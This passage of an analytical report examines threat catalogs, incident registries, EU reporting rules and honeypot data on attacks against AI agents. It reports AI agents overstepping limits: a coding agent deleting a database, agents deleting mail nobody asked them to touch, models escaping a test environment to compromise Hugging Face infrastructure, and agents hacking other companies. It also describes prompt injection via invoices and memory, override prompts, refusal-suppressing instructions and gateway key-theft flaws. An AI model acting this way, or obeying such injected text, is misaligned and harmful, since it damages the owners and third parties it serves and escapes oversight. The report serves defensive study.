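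| 2. Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses its permission to send mail to forward tax files |
| 3. Identity and Privilege Abuse | An attacker uses the agent's access to open the owner's files |
| 4. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An update to an add-on secretly copies every receipt |
| 5. Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs a program that arrived with an email |
| 6. Memory and Context Poisoning | A false note in the agent's memory sends payments to the wrong account for months |
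| 7. Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | A criminal imitates the agent of one of the firm's suppliers |
| 8. Cascading Failures | An error by the invoice agent spreads to the agents that handle payroll and tax |
| 9. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | The owner approves a bad payment because the agent's explanation sounds convincing |
| 10. Rogue Agents | The agent starts deleting mail that nobody asked it to touch |

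The ten categories overlap. A single poisoned invoice could involve the first three, and perhaps the ninth if the owner had to approve something, so two people who counted the same incidents by category could easily get different totals. Some categories also don't require an attacker. *OWASP Top 10 Agentic*, a short guide to the list, defines rogue agents by lost control or unsafe behavior that emerges in the agent itself.

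In its launch post, OWASP (2025) credits hundreds of experts and presents the entries as a response to things that had already gone wrong. It introduces goal hijacking with the example of hidden prompts that turned AI assistants into tools for quietly stealing data. That description fits the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, which is graded as demonstrated in the Agent Incident Registry. The example is therefore evidence that the attack worked on a real product, but not that criminals were using it. In the OWASP (2025) press release, Keren Katz, who co-led the list and works at the security company Tenable, says that companies are "already exposed to Agentic AI attacks", often without knowing that they have agents. She may be right, but "exposed" could mean either that attacks are possible or that they have happened, and these claims need different evidence.

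The order of the ten seems to rest mainly on expert opinion. A lack of incident data may be the reason, as it seems to have been for OWASP's separate Top 10 for applications built on language models. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, every earlier edition of that list was based on judgment. For the 2026 edition, the project checked the experts' vote against incident data for the first time. It gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, and used automated classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs OWASP's generative AI project, said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data for it "to really weigh into the decision making".

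This is a real improvement, but "incident" here includes flaws from vulnerability databases, which someone may have reported and fixed without any criminal ever using them. A category could rank high in such data because researchers enjoy looking for that kind of flaw, or because vendors reliably disclose it. To show what attackers prefer, the project would need to separate the flaws that criminals exploited from those that were only reported.

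The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a third kind of catalog, a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. The January 2024 edition, NIST AI 100-2, sorts attacks into four main classes: evasion, poisoning, privacy and abuse. Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or the model, and abuse attacks feed a system false information from a source it relies on. NIST also distinguishes attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of a model's life at which they happen. This makes the taxonomy useful for describing the attacker in a threat model, but the classes don't show whether an attack has been seen in use, so a poisoning attack that exists only in a paper is in the same class as one that a criminal has carried out.

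### The case for listing attacks before they happen

According to MITRE's fact sheet, ATLAS is meant to raise "community awareness and readiness", and a list of past attacks would often come too late to do that. For example, MITRE added indirect prompt injection to ATLAS in October 2023 and to ATT&CK almost exactly three years later. Until then, a consultant who worked only from ATT&CK would have found no entry for one of the most obvious ways to attack an agent that reads email.

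Other warnings have not been confirmed so far. Nine of the fifteen feasible entries in the table above date from May 2021, including reconstructing training data from a model's answers and tampering with AI hardware on its way to the buyer. More than five years later, MITRE had recorded no realistic demonstration or criminal use of any of the nine. This is weaker evidence that attackers don't use them than it seems, because one of the nine is reading a target company's technical blogs, which attackers almost certainly do and which leaves nothing for an investigator to find.

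Catalogs also give attacks shared names. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), a brief assessment from a software consultancy, reports that without a shared vocabulary teams often overlook risks or treat them as a formality. People who keep records of attacks need a shared vocabulary too. If the accountant's agent forwards a tax file after reading a poisoned invoice, the firm's insurer might record the case as email fraud, its software supplier as a model error, and a regulator as a data breach. Someone searching those records later would not see that all three describe the same kind of attack. Investigators have to name and define indirect prompt injection before they can count cases of it, so if they wait for a count before agreeing on a name, they may end up with neither.

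The maturity field is useful because the name alone isn't evidence. The accountant's consultant can sort ATLAS techniques by maturity and address the realized ones first. But a consultant who kept only the realized techniques in July 2026 would have removed indirect prompt injection from the threat model of an agent that reads strangers' email all day.

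## What incident data exist on AI agents, and what can they show?

The accounting firm's consultant can learn from a maturity grade in ATLAS that someone has used a technique at least once, but needs a record of the event to find out what happened to the victim. Several databases collect such records for AI in general. The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues described in September 2026, covers agents specifically and contains 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to September 5, 2026.

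### How an event gets into the registry

The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, security companies' reports, academic papers, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Many described the same event, so the team looked for shared links or quotations, matching vendors and dates, and similar titles. A single curator checked every proposed match. Merging 115 duplicates left the 487 records.

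The team admitted a record only if it could retrieve at least one source and quote a passage from it, word for word, that establishes the event or the flaw. It preferred first-hand sources such as vendors, researchers and courts, and marked 30 records that rest on second-hand reports as medium confidence. It left another 52 leads out of its statistics because they had no retrievable source. The rule ensures that somebody published each claim, but a published claim could still be wrong because the team did not reproduce the attacks.

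The registry also leaves out many things that people call AI incidents, such as deepfakes, disputes over training data and biased hiring software. A case where someone talks a chatbot into writing something offensive counts only if a concrete security or safety control failed. Each event or campaign that qualifies gets one record, whatever its size, so a malware campaign with thousands of victims has the same weight in the statistics as a flaw that one researcher found and the vendor fixed.

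Kumar and colleagues also sort the records by what the AI did in the event, which they call its causal role:

- Agent acted (380 records): the system took the consequential step itself, as the coding agent on Replit did when it deleted a database.
- AI as target (69 records): someone attacked or exposed the AI system, for example by getting at its credentials.
- Human acted on output (36 records): a person relied on what the AI produced. An accountant who files a return based on a chatbot's invented tax rule would belong here.
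- Elicitation only (2 records): the source merely got a response out of the model.

Some of the systems in the registry aren't language models with tools. It includes 44 records of machines that act in the physical world without generative AI, such as self-driving vehicles. Of these, 43 involved realized harm, almost a quarter of all the registry's records involving realized harm. The registry's totals therefore don't describe language-model agents alone. For their main analysis, Kumar and colleagues use the 336 records in which a generative system acted.

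### Why 38% is not a failure rate

Each record has a disclosure class, separate from its causal role, that describes how the event came to light. The table shows how many records in each class involved realized harm.

| Disclosure class | Records | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an attack, attempt or misuse seen outside research | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure: no adversary triggered the event | 92 | 87 | 95% |
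| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a flaw in a product | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration: researchers staged the attack | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The 38% in the bottom row is an average of two groups of records, one in which nearly every event did harm and one in which almost none did. Hardly any individual class is near 38%. The figure depends on how many records of each kind the team happened to find, so it doesn't measure how often agent incidents cause harm, let alone how likely an agent is to go wrong. If researchers published another hundred harmless flaws next month, the share would drop to 31% without any agent having become safer. If the registry had left out disclosures and demonstrations, the share would be 89%.

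The pattern within the classes isn't surprising either. An agent that deletes a company's database is more likely to make the news than one that is stopped partway. Researchers report flaws to vendors to get them fixed before anyone is harmed, so harm should be rare in that class. In one of the two exceptions, Microsoft's Copilot returned the contents of private code repositories, including working passwords or keys, from a cache. In the other, somebody used an exposed token to publish an unauthorized version of a software package.

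The 84% for events in the wild deserves particular suspicion because it looks like a success rate for attackers. Criminals send many phishing emails that fail, and there's no obvious reason attacks on agents should succeed four times out of five. More likely, victims and security companies mainly write up the attacks that worked. The 18 records in this class without realized harm are probably a small fraction of the failed attempts. The class also includes cases where people misused an agent to attack somebody else, so not all 110 records are attacks on agents.

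Calculating a failure rate for agents requires a denominator, and nobody has one. Aviation does. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that flying earns more trust because official accident records show its safety "on a per mile basis" (Basu, *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*). But Kumar and colleagues note that NASA, which runs a voluntary reporting system for aviation safety, warns that its reports can't be used to estimate how often problems occur. Their own registry has the same limitation, though it gathers what others have published instead of receiving reports directly.

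### Do more autonomous agents cause more harm?

In the registry's 336 records in which a generative system acted, the share with realized harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. The accounting firm's owner might conclude that letting the agent send routine replies by itself makes harm several times as likely.

Kumar and colleagues code autonomy by what the system did in the event, not by how the vendor markets it. An assistant responds to something the user has just started. An approval-gated copilot needs a person's confirmation before taking a consequential action. A semi-autonomous system takes several such actions by itself within a task the user gave it, and a fully autonomous one runs continuously with nobody checking each action. The table uses the team's counts to split the records at each level by how they came to light.

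| Autonomy | Realized harm, all records | In the wild and safety failures | Disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated copilot | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

The rise mostly disappears within each of the last two columns. At every level of autonomy, events in the wild and safety failures usually involved harm, and disclosures and demonstrations almost never did. The levels differ mainly in their mix of records. Only 7 of the 83 assistant records come from the wild or from safety failures, compared with 33 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. When the team recalculated the shares for the full catalog as if every autonomy level had the same mix, the results were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no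 steady rise. The approval-gated figure in particular is based on very few cases.

This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. If fully autonomous agents do cause more accidents, those accidents would enter the registry as safety failures and change the mix in the way the table shows. Adjusting for the mix would then hide a real effect. Alternatively, researchers may have spent more time looking for flaws in popular office assistants, which would produce the same table with no difference in danger. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many agents of each kind were running and what they were doing. Kumar and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about autonomy and warn against drawing one from their numbers.

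### Whose reports fill the registry

The largest source of records is embracethered.com, an independent security research site. It supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main analysis, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share of records with realized harm from 24% to 31%. The ten largest sources, all websites, supplied about half of the records, and excluding them raises the share to 40% but leaves only 166 records. The statistics would therefore change noticeably if one researcher published fewer blog posts.

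This also makes the 24% less precise. The usual 95% interval, which treats every record as independent, is 20% to 29%. But records from the same site tend to resemble each other, and when the team resampled whole sites instead of single records, the interval was 15% to 38%. Even the wider interval describes only the uncertainty within this collection of reports, so it can't be used as a range for the risk of running an agent.

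The information missing from the sources may matter more to a defender. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't describe how any safeguard performed, and the team couldn't establish for any record which tools the agent had privileges to use. Reports of safeguards that worked are rare because an agent that asks for permission and is refused isn't very newsworthy. So the accounting firm's owner can't learn from the registry whether having the agent ask before each email to a new address would have prevented most thefts.

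Some of the coding also rests on judgment. The curator assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person checked them all. The second person could see the initial labels, so the check doesn't measure whether two people would independently agree. The team flagged the causal role as debatable in 113 records. As coded, 33% of the records in which an agent acted involved realized harm, but that share could be anywhere from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable records are decided.

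Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, a software company, and disclose that it sells security products for agents. Anaconda (2026) announced on August 4 that it had bought Enkrypt AI, whose products find and reduce risks in companies' AI systems. Enkrypt AI hosts the registry and holds the copyright. A company in that business benefits when agents look dangerous, so it might be tempted to include borderline cases or label them generously. However, most of the paper's analysis consists of reasons not to draw frightening conclusions from the data. Outsiders can also check some of the team's choices, because the team recorded each merge and label. But a planned process for handling corrections independently of the employer wasn't running when the team froze the data.

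Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the registry's website, makes a slightly stronger claim than the paper. It suggests that with the registry, a claim such as "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents" becomes "a query, not an opinion". A query would settle whether the claim holds for the registry's records, but not whether it holds for attacks on agents in general, since, as the same page says, "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

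The registry is much better as a collection of cases. A single well-documented record can prove that something has happened, however biased the rest are. The consultant could read how each incident began in the in-the-wild records for office assistants, and check whether the firm's threat model is missing any of those entry points. Kumar and colleagues recommend using the registry this way, and they tried it on InjecAgent, a set of security tests for agents, to see which kinds of recorded failure the tests don't cover.

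### The general AI incident databases

Before the registry, anyone looking for attacks on agents had to search databases built for all kinds of AI harms. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which grew out of a spreadsheet that McGregor started around 2018. The word "incident" was chosen deliberately. In his talk for a workshop at NIST, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) noted that words like "accident" and "malfunction" leave out intentional harm. The database had 6,173 reports by May 2026, nearly four times as many as when Apruzzese and colleagues searched it for adversarial examples.

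Several reports can describe the same incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a count of 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four reports per incident. An incident here is an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, so the collection includes both a pedestrian killed by an autonomous car and a wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition match. Every entry has a title, a description, a date, the system, who deployed it, and who was or might have been harmed. Optional fields can cover the attacker's intent or the technical cause, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill these in inconsistently and that most reports have only the basic fields.

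The OECD runs an AI incidents monitor that groups news stories into events. It counts hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents. Its fields describe the harm, its severity, who was affected and where. Because the monitor relies on news coverage, it may miss a successful but unremarkable theft from an accounting firm, while a striking conference demonstration could generate dozens of articles.

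Suppose the firm's agent followed an attacker's instruction in an invoice and forwarded a client's tax file, and a newspaper reported it. The AI Incident Database would list the firm as the deployer and the client as the harmed party. The OECD monitor would classify the harm and record the country where it occurred. Neither database requires anyone to record that the instruction came in an invoice, that the agent had an access token for the mailbox, or whether the owner had to approve the message, though another firm would need these details to know what to change.

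MITRE runs an incident-sharing scheme in which organizations report attacks on their AI systems. It could in principle uncover attacks that victims would never disclose to the press. But MITRE designed it for AI systems in general, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026). The paper found no standard for reporting security incidents that addresses the particular features of agents.

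### What a report on a compromised agent should contain

Pustozerova and colleagues tried to work out what such a standard would need. Two lead authors gathered suggestions from 23 experts at universities, companies and standards bodies. They start from the premise that an attack on an agent unfolds over many steps, whereas an investigator looking at a classifier may need only one input and one output. Each of the agent's steps can look reasonable even when the sequence ends in a theft, and the text that started it may be gone from the model's working context by the time anyone checks.

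The paper lists 17 things to record. The table below picks out the main ones and applies them to the invented invoice attack.

| What to record | What it would tell the firm's investigator |
|---|---|
| The text the agent read, with its source | Whether the invoice contained an instruction, and who sent it |
| The agent's messages and reasoning | When it began to treat the instruction as part of its job |
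| Reads from and writes to memory | Whether it stored a false note that could affect later work |
| Tool calls, with inputs and responses | Which file went to which address |
| Identity and chain of delegation | Whether it acted as the owner, as itself, or for another agent |
| Autonomy, as designed and as used | Whether the owner was supposed to approve the message, and did |

An incident report may need to cover a long history because an agent's memory can delay the effect of an attack. Suppose an attacker plants a false supplier account in the agent's memory in January, and the agent first pays into it in September. The logging rules in the EU's AI Act set a minimum retention period of six months, and a firm that kept logs for only that long would have a record of the payment but not of how the account got into memory. Pustozerova and colleagues also note that these rules don't specify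 any fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so a firm could comply and still lack the evidence.

Delegation can make it hard to tell from a log who acted. An agent may use its owner's permissions or have its own account, and it may pass part of a job to a second agent with different permissions. If a log records only that "the owner's account" opened a file, an investigator can't tell whether it was the owner, the agent, or someone who stole the token. A log may also lack the detail an investigator needs. For example, it might record where on the screen an agent clicked, but not that it clicked "approve".

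Keeping such detailed records also creates risks. A complete log of the accountant's agent would contain tax files, client emails and possibly the tokens that open them, so attackers would have good reason to steal it. European privacy law also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Pustozerova and colleagues add less obvious risks. A compromised agent might alter its own logs. An attacker who knows what the reports include could design an attack that doesn't show up in them. Someone might attack a company to trigger a compulsory report, hoping it reveals trade secrets. If companies use agents to write or analyze the reports, attackers can target those agents too.

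The paper mainly proposes separating the evidence a company keeps from the report it shares. The evidence can be detailed, provided that nobody can change it unnoticed. The shared report would use fixed categories instead of a narrative, as VERIS does, with each category broad enough that readers can't identify the victim. A report that reads "Professional services firm, email agent, indirect prompt injection" protects the accountant's privacy, but it leaves out the trick the next firm would want to know. Pustozerova and colleagues consider the right level of detail an open question.

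They also point to aviation, where European rules combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, remove identities from the reports, and protect people who report from punishment. That seems a sensible model, but aviation has relatively few operators and a long habit of investigating accidents, while any small firm can install an agent in an afternoon.

The list comes from expert opinion, and no one has yet tested it by trying to reconstruct real attacks with and without each item. It may well be longer than most cases need. For the poisoned invoice, the text the agent read and the tool calls that followed would probably show most of what happened, and a small firm might be able to keep those two records. The paper warns that too much paperwork could defeat the purpose, and doesn't say which items should be required.

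More than 120 organizations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, back a proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps with agents and keep detailed records of them. This could produce better data than news reports do, depending on how the final rules define a mishap, but it would cover only the companies that sign up.

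### Who has to report in Europe

The EU's AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents, and both fall mainly on the companies that provide AI, not on customers like the accounting firm. The first, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. An agent that answers an accountant's email probably isn't on the list.

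A provider covered by Article 73 must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of the law, according to *Article 73*, the Future of Life Institute's reproduction of the legal text. A company that builds the system on its own general-purpose model reports instead to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI.

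Article 73 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, but it may have little to apply to in practice until the rules for high-risk systems take effect. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27 according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed those rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

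The definition of a serious incident also limits what gets reported. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, the incident has to lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Pustozerova and colleagues stress that a compromise doesn't qualify unless it leads to harm. If an attacker took control of a high-risk agent, looked around and left, the provider might have nothing to report, even though this would be one of the most useful events for someone building a threat model to know about.

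The second duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced models on the market. Article 55 requires them to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining that power.

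A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Its provisions, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, give a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. The limits for other kinds of harm range from two to 15 days. The first report covers the harm, the victims and the chain of events. The final report, due within 60 days after the incident is resolved, adds the causes, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Companies keep their documentation for at least five years, which would be long enough for the January memory attack.

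This would capture much of what the registry lacks. But the code covers models, and has no separate items for memory writes, tool permissions or delegation. Its drafters expected only about five to 15 companies to fall under the duty. Those companies could report an attack on a customer's agent only if they learned of it, and the AI Office must keep their reports confidential. If the accountant's agent leaks a tax file, the firm may need to notify a data-protection regulator, but there's a good chance nobody will file a report under the AI Act.

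The first real test of the EU AI Act's incident-reporting duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models, with no outside attacker involved, escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office and the public. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the act but that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the act reaches.

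The Cyber Resilience Act may prove more useful for learning about attackers. Since September 11, 2026, it has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Active exploitation of a vulnerability is enough to require a report, so a manufacturer might have to report a flaw in an agent before anyone has suffered serious harm. It's less clear how the requirement applies to prompt injection. A vendor can identify and fix a bug in its login page, but it may regard a model's tendency to follow instructions in an invoice as a known limitation of the technology and not report it.

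## What do attackers do to AI services left open on the internet?

Incident reports depend on a victim noticing an attack and telling someone. Researchers can avoid this dependence by running a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users, and recording everything that visitors send to it.

Suppose the accounting firm's owner doesn't want tax records going to an AI company, so the owner runs the agent's model on a server in the office. The bookkeeper sometimes works from home, so the owner makes the server reachable from the internet and never sets a password. Several teams have put decoy servers like this online, and their results give a fair idea of what would happen to the firm's server.

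### What a honeypot can record

Honeypots differ in how much of a real system they contain. A low-interaction honeypot returns prepared answers and runs nothing a visitor sends. A medium-interaction honeypot also tracks what each visitor has done and adjusts its answers. A high-interaction honeypot is a working system that an attacker can break into.

Most attacks take several steps, each depending on the one before. Someone who wants to mine cryptocurrency on a stranger's server has to check that it answers, use a flaw to run a command, download the mining program and start it. A low-interaction honeypot can record the check and often the command, but it doesn't have the flaw, so the attack ends early and researchers have to guess the rest. Such decoys would record far more probing than complete attacks even if every visitor meant to go further.

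Attackers can also recognize a decoy. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) lists several giveaways. A decoy with no model behind it can't answer a question that takes reasoning, it eventually repeats itself, and it may reply in milliseconds when a real model would need seconds. Hammouchi and Lenzini's low-interaction decoy imitated 14 AI services for eight weeks between May and July 2026 and received 24,192 requests from 2,342 internet addresses, 71% of which sent a single request. The decoy could also detect the use of planted credentials and record long sessions with agent tools, but neither occurred. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute this mainly to their setup, because they hadn't leaked the credentials anywhere that thieves look, and because the attackers most capable of a long session are also the most likely to spot a fake.

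Researchers know how many honeypots they ran and for how long, so they can calculate how often strangers approach an unprotected server. The Agent Incident Registry lacks such a denominator. Honeypot researchers still can't calculate how often attacks on real servers succeed. Some visitors also aren't hostile, because companies such as Shodan and Censys scan the whole internet to catalog what is connected to it.

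### Three months of visitors to a fake model server

Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computers, requires no password by default. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, cite a count of 152,137 Ollama servers reachable from the internet over about a year. They built a decoy called Ollure that imitates Ollama without running a model. They put a low-interaction and a medium-interaction version in a commercial data center in Frankfurt, and another pair on a university network. To make the decoys convincing, they timed a real Ollama server and copied its delays. The medium-interaction version could also do simple arithmetic and repeat a phrase on request.

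From June 29 to September 20, 2026, the four decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Requests for information about the server or its models made up 79.4% of them. Another 19.3% were requests for a model to process text, and 1.4% were attempts to download, create, upload or delete a model. The table gives some of the individual commands, with shares calculated from the paper's counts. One address could use several commands, so the last column can't be added up.

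| What the visitor asked for | Share of requests | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A list of models, through Ollama's own command | 35.3% | 35.1% |
| A response to a single prompt | 18.2% | 36.3% |
| A response in a chat | 1.0% | 6.2% |
| Download of a model | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Creation of a model | 0.04% | 0.6% |

More than a third of the addresses tried to get an answer out of a model, about twice the share of requests that did so. The request counts depend heavily on a few persistent programs. One address sent 63,690 requests to the low-interaction decoys, over a fifth of the total, while a typical address sent a decoy two or three. The low-interaction decoys received 70% of all requests, even though slightly fewer addresses visited them than visited the other decoys.

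Few of the prompts asked for anything the sender could use. About 57% were arithmetic, such as multiplying seven by eight, and many others asked the model to repeat a number, reverse a word or say hello. Elzer and colleagues read these as checks on whether the server works and what kind of model it has. Both thieves looking for a free model and researchers counting open servers would send such prompts. Only 19 prompts asked for something plainly harmful, such as a drug recipe.

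The clearer attacks were a small part of the traffic. Of the 3,832 download requests, 2,232 used made-up names, apparently to test access. Another 501 asked for "abliterated" models, which are altered so that they no longer refuse requests. In 55 cases the visitor tried to reach files on the server, including cloud credentials. Of the 121 attempts to create a model, 27 carried a message in which a "small business" said it had found a flaw in the system and asked for a Bitcoin donation. Five set up a character called Drakonchik, one version of which was instructed to recruit students for a "sovereign" AI research group. Others contained code for mining cryptocurrency. Elzer and colleagues don't count these separately, but they were all attempts to create a model, so they made up at most 0.04% of all requests.

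The paper also reports prompt injection and attempts to use the model as an agent, again without totals. Some of the evidence is thin. One visitor told the model in French to ignore its instructions and supply the link to a well-known joke music video. Another submitted an instruction to send users' data to a placeholder web address that can't receive anything, which looks more like a test than an attempt to steal data. Elzer and colleagues interpret requests that mention tools, such as reading a file or checking the weather, as attempts to make the server do those things. But on a service like Ollama the caller normally supplies and runs the tools, so some of these visitors may have been connecting their own agents to somebody else's model.

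The decoys recorded no indirect prompt injection. This is unsurprising, because Ollure doesn't read email or web pages, where an attacker could leave instructions.

Other decoys have received similar attention. HIVE-AI, which imitated five AI services at a single site, collected 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days, or 834 a day, according to Elzer and colleagues. Ollure's decoys averaged 866 a day each, but the similarity is probably luck, since they ranged from 244 to 1,859 depending on their location and design. Earlier, between October 2025 and January 2026, decoys run by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,000 sessions, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports about 80,000 requests that only checked which models were available,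 some by asking how many states there are in the US.

### Stolen computing time

Zenity, whose research supplied many of the agent techniques in ATLAS, runs a larger network of decoys across several cloud providers and regions. Its research group, Zenity Labs, published five posts about the decoys on June 30, 2026. According to Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, the company turns the findings directly into detection rules for the security product it sells.

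That interest matters when judging how Zenity interprets the traffic. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* reports about 60,000 requests between February and June that checked whether a server was running, and about 31,000 that read its list of models. Zenity accepts that harmless researchers use the same methods, but argues that the volume and the "absence of verified intent" suggest a malicious campaign. The volume is weak evidence of this, because two addresses together sent about 44,000 greetings. The stronger evidence is that security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious. However, Zenity says in another post that three addresses deserve more scrutiny because those services had *not* flagged them, so it's unclear what Zenity would have counted as a sign of innocence.

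Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes the visitors behind those three addresses, who pointed their own agents at the decoys in March 2026 to get a free model. None of them needed a software flaw, because an agent's program and its model can run on different computers, and the user chooses where the program sends its requests. One visitor was running Strix, an automated tool for testing a website's defenses, with instructions to attack a real French auction site. Repeated retries suggest that a person was steering it, and Zenity blocked the attempt. Another visitor connected a set of 150 hacking tools but gave it no target. The third used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with instructions written to suppress refusals, and accidentally revealed a GitHub account.

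Zenity also describes a group that ran a multi-agent system and had used up its paid credits. The group's error logs showed that it was using an exposed server as a backup. This resembles mining cryptocurrency on hijacked computers, except that the thief takes a model's answers instead of coins. If the accounting firm's server passed requests on to a commercial model, the firm would get the bill, and perhaps a complaint from the auction site.

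### How quickly attackers use new flaws

A company that uses models from several providers may send all its requests through a gateway, a program that stores the key for each provider and chooses where each request goes. LiteLLM is a widely used one. An attacker who takes over a gateway can get every key it holds, so a gateway is a better target than a server with one model.

Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* reports that attackers exploited several flaws within a day of publication. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* gives the dates for one of them, CVE-2026-35029, which lets people without the right permission change a gateway's settings and read its files. The flaw became public on April 6, 2026, and attempts to change the settings reached the decoys the next day. The decoys had been running since February, so the announcement plausibly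 prompted the attempts. But Zenity's record of attacks on a much older LiteLLM flaw also starts on April 7, so the date may partly reflect a new scanning campaign or a change to the decoys, rather than how fast attackers reacted to the announcement.

In another of Zenity's examples, attempts to steal keys or take over the gateway's server came in May, at least three weeks after the flaw was disclosed on April 10. The flaw, CVE-2026-40217, lets an intruder run code on that server. Zenity says attackers were exploiting it within five days of disclosure, but Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* shows that 520 of the 569 requests were identical harmless checks, all sent on April 15, the day the fix came out. An owner who updated within two weeks would have had the fix before the May attempts.

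Updating quickly doesn't always help. The older flaw, CVE-2024-6587, lets an attacker make a gateway send its keys to a server the attacker chooses. LiteLLM's developers fixed it in 2024, but the fix left a closely related route open until spring 2026. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports that Zenity's decoys received 2,721 requests using the flaw or its variants, and that 2,704 of them tried to steal the gateway's keys by the route the fix had missed. They came from a small number of addresses, most of which sent exactly 159 requests on a single day, so one automated tool was probably responsible.

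### Attacks that got further

Decoy systems, or honeypots, that let an attack continue can show what intruders do once they're inside. In *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, the cloud security company Wiz reports that attackers ran commands and installed cryptocurrency miners on its honeypots. Some intruders knew the software well. They took LiteLLM's main key from the running program's memory, and on another server they hid a miner in a folder that looked as if it belonged to an AI coding tool.

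Wiz also reports prompt injection against several programs for building agents, including LangChain and Flowise. It says attackers told the agent to run a command that contacted an outside address, which would confirm that the agent had obeyed, and installed a miner when this worked. Wiz didn't capture the prompts. It reconstructed a likely one from the commands the servers ran, and an ordinary flaw that lets outsiders run commands might have left similar traces. If the attacks did use prompt injection, they are stronger evidence than anything from Ollure, because an agent took an action with real consequences. Separately, another security company, Sekoia, ran a decoy Flowise server. One attacker stole credentials from it and then tried to misuse its agent.

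Hammouchi and Lenzini captured a more elaborate tool for stealing credentials. Three IP addresses sent it to their fake LiteLLM gateway in 601 requests, 2.5% of the gateway's traffic. On a real server, it would have looked for about 80 kinds of stored secret, including keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and the payment company Stripe, and then used the server's cloud account to find more. A second version that supported more cloud systems appeared three days after the first, so someone was still developing the tool.

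### What official lists record as exploited

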